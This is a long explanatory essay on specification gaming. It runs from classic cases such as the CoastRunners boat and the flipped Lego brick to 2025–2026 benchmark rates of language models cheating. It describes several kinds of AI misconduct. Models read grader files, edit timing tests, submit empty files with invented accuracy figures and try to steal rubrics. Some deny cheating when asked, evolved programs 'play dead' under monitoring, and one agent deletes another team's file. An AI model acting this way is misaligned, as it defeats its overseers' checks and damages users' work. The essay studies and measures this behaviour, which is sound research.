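# Is specification gaming a rare bug? The belief and the evidence

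## What specification gaming is, and the belief that it is rare

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. Researchers have recorded it in simulated robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. People who are new to it often assume that an example is a programming error of a kind that occurs occasionally in laboratories and is quickly fixed.

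The best-known example is a boat race, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI trained an agent (a program that acts in some environment) to play a game called CoastRunners. Most players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to knock them over each time. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

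### Specifications and proxies

A system's specification is everything that defines success for it. For the boat, this includes the reward, the number the agent receives for its actions, and the course it trained on. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the word in this broad sense in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The broad sense fits the boat because the points system alone did not produce the circling. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the boat would have circled forever on a track with no lagoon or with its targets in slightly different places.

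The game's score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (a perfect description of the designer's wishes), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In CoastRunners, these were respectively winning the race, scoring points and circling in a lagoon.

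Designers have good reasons to use proxies. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and returning it to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that a reward for winning alone would give them nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Their paper cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

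*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, defines the relation between proxy and aim mathematically. A policy, π, is a rule by which an agent picks its actions. J_proxy(π) is the average reward the policy earns under the proxy, and J_true(π) is the average it earns under the reward the designer has in mind. The two rewards form a hackable pair if some switch from one policy to another raises J_proxy while lowering J_true, as switching from racing to circling does. The paper proves that when an agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions partly by chance, nearly every pair is hackable. The only exceptions are trivial pairs, in which the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant and so gives no guidance. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable pairs do exist. The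 theorem concerns which switches are possible, so it doesn't establish how often training arrives at a harmful policy.

### How a score shapes a system

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the boat, works by trial and error. The agent starts with more or less random actions. When some of them lead to reward, the algorithm adjusts the agent so that it is more likely to repeat them in similar situations. After many rounds, the agent mostly does whatever has brought the most reward. In evolutionary search, a program generates many candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the best, and repeats the process with altered copies of those. In both methods, the specification is the only source of information about what the designer intended.

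Specification gaming seems to depend little on whether a system uses reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm. Dharna and colleagues describe a project that searched for ways a simulated humanoid could walk with each foot on the ground for every possible share of the time. The researchers assumed that a share of zero was impossible. Then they removed a rule that ended the trial whenever the torso dropped too low, and the reinforcement-learning agent fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier found much the same solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped upside down.

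Language models first learn, without any such reward, to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a large model at this stage continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to senators, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions and good replies, and then with reinforcement learning.

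One source of reward for this later training is human judgement. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is about 88 percent. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". If the people comparing answers tended to pick longer ones, the reward model may score length itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this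 as an example of reward hacking, in which the language model learns to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality.

The other main source of reward is an automatic check. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), contrasts training against "a *learned* judge" with training against a program, such as an exact-match check on an answer or a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares its output with the correct one. The model is rewarded only if the check passes. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), developers adopted such checks partly to keep models from exploiting reward models. But a check is also a proxy. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists passing unit tests as a stand-in for working code, alongside user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation. If the tests for a sorting program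 try only three lists, a program that stores those three answers and sorts nothing will pass.

### Bugs, tampering and wrong goals

An ordinary bug is code that fails to do what its author wrote it to do. CoastRunners counted its targets correctly, and the learning algorithm correctly raised the score. An engineer could have checked both programs line by line without finding the cause of the circling.

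The distinction is harder to draw when an agent exploits a real bug. Dharna and colleagues include a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiding team learned to push ramps into a corner at the right angle to send them through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them. The physics simulator had an ordinary bug, and the hiders' use of it was specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues trace the underlying fault in such cases to the designers' unexamined assumptions about the simulator.

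Reward tampering means raising the score by interfering with how a computer calculates or stores it. The boat exploited a badly chosen measure without interfering with the points counter. Krakovna and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case of tampering, in which a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. They list avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, so the two are not sharply separated in practice.

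In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal even though the reward is right, so correcting the reward would not help. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing, but had trained it only on courses where a line of green buoys led to the finish. The boat might have learned to follow green buoys. During training, this would have looked the same as trying to finish, but on a new course with the buoys elsewhere, the boat would have followed them instead of heading for the finish.

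Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" to mean the same thing. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploiting rewards during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation, even after training has ended. They count an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. Their definition therefore covers systems already in use as well as those still in training.

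### Three claims in one belief

The belief that specification gaming is a rare bug combines three claims: that programmers can patch it, that it seldom happens, and that it will not occur in real use. One claim can be true when another is false, since a fault may be easy to patch but occur every day, or be very rare but occur in real use, such as in a hospital.

The best evidence that known loopholes can be patched, one at a time, is the record of quick repairs. A programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent stopped in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. In another experiment from Dharna and colleagues' collection, human judges watched a simulated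 claw that was supposed to grasp objects. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Companies also have commercial reasons to make such repairs. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay that urges more safety researchers to work on the problem, concedes that AI companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking.

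The argument that specification gaming is rare starts with how examples become public. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 from across the field. Few people write up training runs in which the agent did what its designers hoped, so the collection would look much the same whether gaming occurred in one run in ten or one in a hundred thousand. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the boat that imperfect proxies often work well. Rudner and Toner add that some of the greatest advances in machine learning came in tasks with good-enough proxies, such as labelling images. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", but that is an impression rather than a measured rate.

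The argument that specification gaming is rare in real use depends on testing to catch it. Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that the simplest cases, such as a simulated robot that exploits a simulator bug, usually become obvious well before deployment. They added that most machine-learning systems then in use did narrow jobs like detecting credit card fraud, where people would often notice a specification problem quickly and the damage would probably be small. But they wrote before chatbots and coding agents came into wide use, and they worried more about subtle errors that appear only over long periods or at large scale. More recent support comes from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which examined two studies of reward hacking in language models and found a weak positive signal in both. It concluded that neither study establishes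 how readily the behaviour would emerge in realistic deployment without the experimenters' special training sequence or prompting. This objection is fair, though it covers only two studies.

### Who holds the belief

Most accounts of this belief come from people who reject it. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who published a list of examples, has reported that people who see a single example often respond that one can just close the loophole. The 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues describes the impression that agents exploiting simulator bugs are "amusing but less interesting" and irrelevant to the real world. The post applies this impression only to simulator bugs, and raises it in order to answer it. Neither account names anyone who holds the view.

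Well-known sceptics about AI risk have made related claims, usually while discussing something else. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to the claim about real use. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a text adapted from the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that AI is like any other technology, "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". Pinker was arguing against the idea that a superintelligent machine with a careless goal might destroy humanity, for example by turning all matter into paper clips, and was not discussing cases like the boat in the lagoon.

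In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker conceded that "stuff could go wrong" with a system given one simple goal, but doubted that actual AI systems would have that problem. He said engineers should test any system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell, a computer scientist, replied that testing misses errors even in ordinary products. Intel, for example, tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuitry.

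Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the closest thing to the patching claim in a 2019 online exchange with Russell. The exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, followed *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an opinion piece LeCun wrote with Tony Zador. LeCun and Russell argued about whether a very capable robot sent to fetch coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun called such behaviour "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and wanted a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems surface. But he also agreed that good objectives are hard to design and expected mistakes, which is different from calling them rare. He gave Facebook as an example of quick correction, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time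 spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved the opposite, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

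## Whether it is a bug: Rob Miles's nine examples and Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna posted her list in April 2018 as a spreadsheet of 30 examples gathered from several existing lists, with a form anyone could use to submit more. Readers had contributed another 20 by the time she reviewed the project, and in April 2020 she and her colleagues put the total at around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet from 2021 or later, has 62 entries, nearly all with a named source.

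Krakovna has acknowledged that other people did the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. She put the entries into one format, tidied some of the summaries and decided which cases to include. She meant to include only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely surprising or second-rate. At the review, she estimated that the list had taken her about ten hours.

Rob Miles, a science communicator who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, drew on Krakovna's list for his 2020 video *9 Examples of Specification Gaming*. In a 2023 video that he narrated for another channel, Rational Animations, he said he had picked nine particularly interesting examples, "but this effect happens all the time". Nine examples picked for their interest can't show how often the effect occurs, but they can help answer whether the fault in such cases is a programming bug. The cases below come from the list,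 where readers can trace them to their origins.

### Where the designers went wrong

Sometimes the designers chose a bad measure. In 1994 Karl Sims used evolutionary search to breed virtual creatures for speed. The creatures grew very tall and fell over, because a tall body moves fast as it topples. In 2008 Krcah wanted creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the height reached by the block of its body that had started closest to the ground, so being tall did not by itself raise the score. The creatures grew a long vertical pole and flipped over, which lifted the low block without a jump.

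Human judges can be fooled too, as they were by the simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Krakovna and colleagues note that people often find it easier to recognise success than to specify it in advance, which makes human feedback attractive. But a reward model trained on that feedback can also make mistakes. Krakovna's list includes several Atari games in which agents found such mistakes. In Private Eye, the reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't. In Hero, it rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider. More feedback can correct errors like these once somebody notices them.

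In other cases, the flaw was in the simulated world. In 2019, Code Bullet, who makes programming videos, tried to teach a simulated robot to walk. The physics software handled overlapping body parts badly and produced forces that no real body would feel. The robot hooked one leg into the other and used those forces to slide along the ground.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolutionary search, produced repairs that exploited the tests used to score them. In one experiment that Weimer described in 2013, the test compared the repaired program's output with the correct output, stored in a text file. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and printed nothing. In another, the program was supposed to sort a list, but the test checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

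Deleting the file was reward tampering because it interfered with the stored answers that determined the score. Krakovna wrote in her review that nobody yet had a real example of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because the agents of the time could take too few kinds of action. GenProg came close because the code it edited could delete files. Language models that work as coding agents can also delete files, and some have altered their own scoring.

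Krakovna and colleagues blame all such behaviour on the specification, not the learning algorithm. Someone testing a new algorithm on Atari games may even welcome an exploit, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to score. They add that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. Specification gaming therefore differs substantially from an ordinary bug, because improving the learning algorithm can make it worse.

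### Why the robot flipped the brick

In a 2017 project by Popov and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, because the designers reasoned that if this face was one brick's height above the table, the red brick must be on top of the blue one. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down on the table instead, which raised its bottom face to that height.

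The post by Krakovna and colleagues suggested that the reward increased with height. A reader asked why the arm hadn't gone on to place the upturned brick on the blue one, which would have earned more under that rule. Krakovna explained that the arm received a fixed reward once the brick's bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up, so flipping the brick earned the same reward as stacking it.

When two behaviours earn the same reward, reinforcement learning favours the easier one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flipping the brick and stacking it each earn one point, and that an untrained arm, moving more or less at random, flips the brick once in 50 attempts and stacks it once in 5,000. Over 10,000 attempts it earns 200 points from flipping and 2 from stacking, so training strengthens flipping a hundred times as often as stacking.

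Suppose that later in training, the arm succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts to flip and 5 percent of its attempts to stack. An attempt to flip earns 0.9 points on average, and an attempt to stack earns 0.05. To become good at stacking, the arm would have to give up most of its reward during a long period of practice. Even perfect stacking would earn only 0.1 points more than flipping already does.

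A larger reward for stacking might not change this. If the designers gave 10 points for a completed stack, the untrained arm would still earn only 20 points from stacking in its first 10,000 attempts, against 200 from flipping. The more direct fix is to stop rewarding the flip. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. No line of code in the original reward was faulty, and the rule about 3 centimetres worked as written.

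### Whether patching works

Those two conditions are easy to propose after reading about the Lego brick, and people usually react to a single example by suggesting a fix like this. Krakovna found that a list of 50 examples made it easier to see that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. One loophole can look obvious in hindsight, but it is much harder to believe a designer would have foreseen all fifty.

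The fifty loopholes don't by themselves show that patching fails, because they come from dozens of unrelated projects. If each project had a single loophole and its designers closed it, then patching worked fifty times. Showing that patching fails would require examples of systems that had several loopholes, or that found a new one after a repair.

The list contains some of both. Sims's creatures found at least three exploits. Besides falling over, they clapped parts of their bodies together to get free energy from a fault in how the simulator handled collisions, and they twitched to build up small errors until they were travelling at impossible speeds. A 2018 project on the Atari game Qbert found two. In one, the player lured an opponent off a cliff, earned enough points for an extra life, and repeated this forever. In the other, the player triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and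 gave the player close to a million points.

The clearest case of a failed repair comes from a 2001 paper by Wilke and colleagues on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. A researcher wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to "play dead" under the test conditions and replicate quickly elsewhere. The researcher then randomised the test's inputs so that the organisms could no longer detect it easily. In response, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some fast replicators passed each test by chance.

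Other repairs have held, including the ones for the Pokémon agent and the grasping claw. Closing a loophole sometimes solves the problem, but sometimes the system finds another loophole. This seems harder to prevent with more capable systems. Rogero reports that present-day AI agents often escalate when someone blocks one way of cheating. Even when patches work, designers usually learn of a loophole because a system has already used it, which is harmless when the system is only moving a simulated brick.

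### Whether a proxy can be free of loopholes

A designer can almost never patch every loophole in a proxy reward if the agent may choose among all policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in nearly every such case, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, the designer can remove every loophole.

Another invented example with bricks shows how both results can be true. The designers value a neat stack at 2 points, a crooked stack at 1 and no stack at 0. Their proxy can't distinguish a neat stack from a crooked one, so it gives either one 1 point.

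| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks neatly | 1 | 2 |
| Always stacks crookedly | 1 | 1 |
| Never stacks | 0 | 0 |
| Stacks neatly 60% of the time, otherwise drops the brick | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Suppose the robot can choose only among the policies in the top three rows. It can then raise the proxy reward only by switching from never stacking to one of the two kinds of stacking. Both switches also raise the true reward, so the proxy is unhackable, even though it is crude.

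The same proxy becomes hackable when we add the policy in the bottom row, a careful robot that drops the brick 40 percent of the time. If the robot switches from this policy to stacking crookedly every time, its proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 1 while its true reward falls from 1.2 to 1. The proxy became hackable only because the range of things the robot could do changed.

The general result has a similar explanation. A policy's average reward depends on how often it brings about each outcome and how much reward that outcome earns. When an agent can adjust those frequencies by any small amount, it can trade a little of one outcome for a little more of another. If the proxy and the true reward put different relative values on the outcomes, some such trade will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Patching can remove particular trades. To remove all of them, the designers would need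 a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, which amounts to writing down what they want in full. They could also restrict what the system can do, but a neural network can vary its behaviour in millions of small ways, which gives it far more options than a choice among three policies.

The definition of "hackable" counts a loss of a thousandth of a point the same as a total failure. A hackable reward may also never be hacked, because training may not reach the harmful policy. In the Lego case, training found the flip because flipping was easy. If flipping the brick had been harder than stacking it, the same flawed reward would probably have produced an arm that stacked bricks, and the case would not have appeared on a list of specification gaming examples.

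### How good the list is as evidence

One entry is clearly a programming bug. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues were training a text generator on human preferences when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, which rewarded the model most for the text people liked least. A flipped reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language, so the output was fluent and obscene. The model maximised the reward it received, so the case fits the literal definition of specification gaming. It also fits the popular belief, because somebody made a mistake and correcting the sign would fix it.

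Roughly a third of the 62 entries involve a fault in a simulator, a game or other software. A sceptic could reasonably say that these are bugs too, and that the real world has no simulator to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues blame the designer's assumptions in such cases, and reply that designers can make the same mistake outside a simulator. The designers of a system for managing city traffic might assume that the vehicle-routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a clever enough agent might find one. Krakovna and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

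This is a good reply to the charge of irrelevance, but a simulator bug is still a bug, and repairing the collision code stops the sliding. So for about a third of the list, the popular belief is right about the fault and probably too optimistic about how many more there are. It fits most of the other entries poorly. Some of them didn't involve a simulator. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own regular signal. The search instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

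Some entries are debatable examples of gaming. In a football simulation, a player facing only the goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper then had to throw it back in, which left the player with a clear shot at the goal. A coach might call that a clever tactic. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent made a key reappear through what looked like a software flaw, but according to the entry, the game's makers may have intended it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to separate exploits from welcome inventions, such as Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

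The sources are also uneven. In one often-repeated story, the owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The source is a tweet by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh. Another entry, about an image classifier that worked out the right labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive, relies on a comment on the forum Hacker News, under an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. Either story may be true, but neither comes with data that anyone could check. Most of the list, however, cites research papers.

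The contents have also changed over time. Mind Matters (2018) quoted an entry about a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018) described a model that judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph included a ruler. Neither case is in the later copy.

None of this much weakens the list as evidence of what specification gaming is. In dozens of documented cases the software worked and the fault lay in the designer's measure, which is enough to refute the idea that specification gaming is always a programming slip. The list still can't show how common it is, because the entries run from 1983 to 2021 and nobody counted the projects that went as planned. Even the number of known cases depends partly on publicity. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions that a burst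 of attention had brought in new submissions, which suggests that many more cases had gone unreported, though it doesn't show how many.

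## How often language models do it in tests

Tests can measure how often language models game specifications, which a list of examples can't show. Researchers give a model many tasks, define what counts as cheating, and calculate the exploit rate, the share of runs in which the model cheated by that definition. Since mid-2025, researchers have published rates from zero to 95 percent.

### Tests in which most runs involved cheating

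METR, an organisation that evaluates new AI models, published some of the first figures in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It caught OpenAI's o3 exploiting how a test timed or measured its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded similar behaviour. One model that was supposed to make a program faster decided instead to change the number of repetitions in the timing test, which would improve the reported speed-up. It wrote that this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

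METR also tried asking the model not to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the methods that the designer of the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| A statement that Alzheimer's researchers would use the work, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

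The table gives no run counts. Every rate is a multiple of 5, so each could come from as few as 20 runs. The drop from 80 to 70 percent would then be a difference of only two runs, so the figures can't show that one wording works better than another. But none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour.

METR reported a similar rate in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. It used various elaborate methods to try to steal the grading rubric from the testing software, and the figure includes tries that failed.

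In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an agent has to repair real faults in open-source software. NIST, the US standards agency, points out about a related version that the software's maintainers have already fixed these faults in later releases, so an agent may be able to look up the repair. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This counts as gaming because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the model can find the repair itself, though a programmer at work might reasonably look it up.

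### Tests in which cheating was uncommon

Thaman, an independent researcher, found much lower rates on tasks that could be solved honestly. Thaman's benchmark covers technical work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each of 13 models attempted 40 of these multi-step tasks, plus 35 chains in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. Thaman used fixed rules to check the record of each run for signs of cheating, such as reading the grader's files, editing the scoring code or faking the output of a skipped step.

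In one task, the model had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers from it in two commands. In another task, the model had to train and evaluate a small prediction program. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained program, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

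Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With a sample this size, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to 1.3 percent.

Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and had the same early training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation in the sample) of 0.1 to 2.6 percent. R1-Zero's interval was 10.0 to 18.5 percent, and it cheated more in all four kinds of task. This is good evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training encouraged cheating, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways. The Claude models that scored zero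 had also gone through reinforcement learning, as part of broader safety and helpfulness training.

### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 had specification gaming rates of 0, about 80 and 63 percent respectively in these tests. The tests differed in almost everything that affects the rate, so the figures don't show that the models suddenly got worse after version 4.5.

Tests differ in how much opportunity they give models to exploit loopholes. Thaman's ordinary set-up left scoring scripts and related data where the agent could read them, as many public benchmarks do. When Thaman restricted access to those files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models still completed about as many tasks, 82.8 percent compared with 83.2. This suggests that designers can patch loopholes, at least the ones they know about.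 Thaman expects such measures to help less as models find subtler exploits.

Difficulty matters as well. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and some decoys, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 commands instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
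|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much by themselves, but if difficulty had no effect, at least one of the 13 models would very likely have shown a decrease. In the chained tasks, cheating increased sharply once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

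Rates also depend on who judges and what they look for. In tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST looked for runs in which an agent had solved a challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. It found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) puts NIST's result at 0.3 percent of runs. Kouremetis's audit of newer models on hacking challenges found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes. That audit also counted models that read the answers from the test's own infrastructure, so the two audits used different definitions of cheating and covered different models.

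Researchers don't agree on how far to trust the judges. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026) considers both human and AI judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in its tasks and uses software to record when a model uses one. Thaman checked the benchmark's rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed cases. Asking the model itself whether it cheated seems to be a poor method. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Constantin (2026) reports in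 *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked.

Finally, researchers count different things. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 challenges under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs in all. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the challenges but solved 26.1 percent honestly. So 15.4 percent of these runs passed by cheating, which is 37.1 percent of all passes. Kouremetis also reports that models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs, which presumably includes failed attempts. Someone could honestly quote 15, 33 or 37 percent for the same set of runs. Cursor's 63 percent is a share of successes, so successful cheating must make up a smaller share of all 731 runs unless every run succeeded.

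Instructions against cheating worked better in Kouremetis's study than in METR's. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Four cheated more under a stricter prompt, but some of those increases could be chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

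### The newest models

A sceptic can point to much lower figures from December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a reward-hacking score for 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

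OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and its GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, and four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent.

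These figures are strong evidence for the sceptic. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers can't train on them directly. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public tests itself. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the company's Sol model. OpenAI adds that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. If the two sets of tests are at all comparable, OpenAI made a lot of progress in half a year.

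The exact ranking is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to Astra's or nearly twice the published figure. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happened. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent, yet it would be quite unreliable on one kind of task.

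The low rates also come from particular models tested in particular conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. This result and Thaman's results on harder tasks suggest that a model's score on one set of scenarios poorly predicts its behaviour when the task or the instructions change.

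### What 0.8 percent means over many runs

Even a model that rarely cheats is likely to do so at least once over many runs. If it cheats with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.8 percent per run, the chance over 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. At 4.1 percent per run, it is about 98 percent. A company that gave an agent thousands of such tasks should expect some cheating even from the best model in the table.

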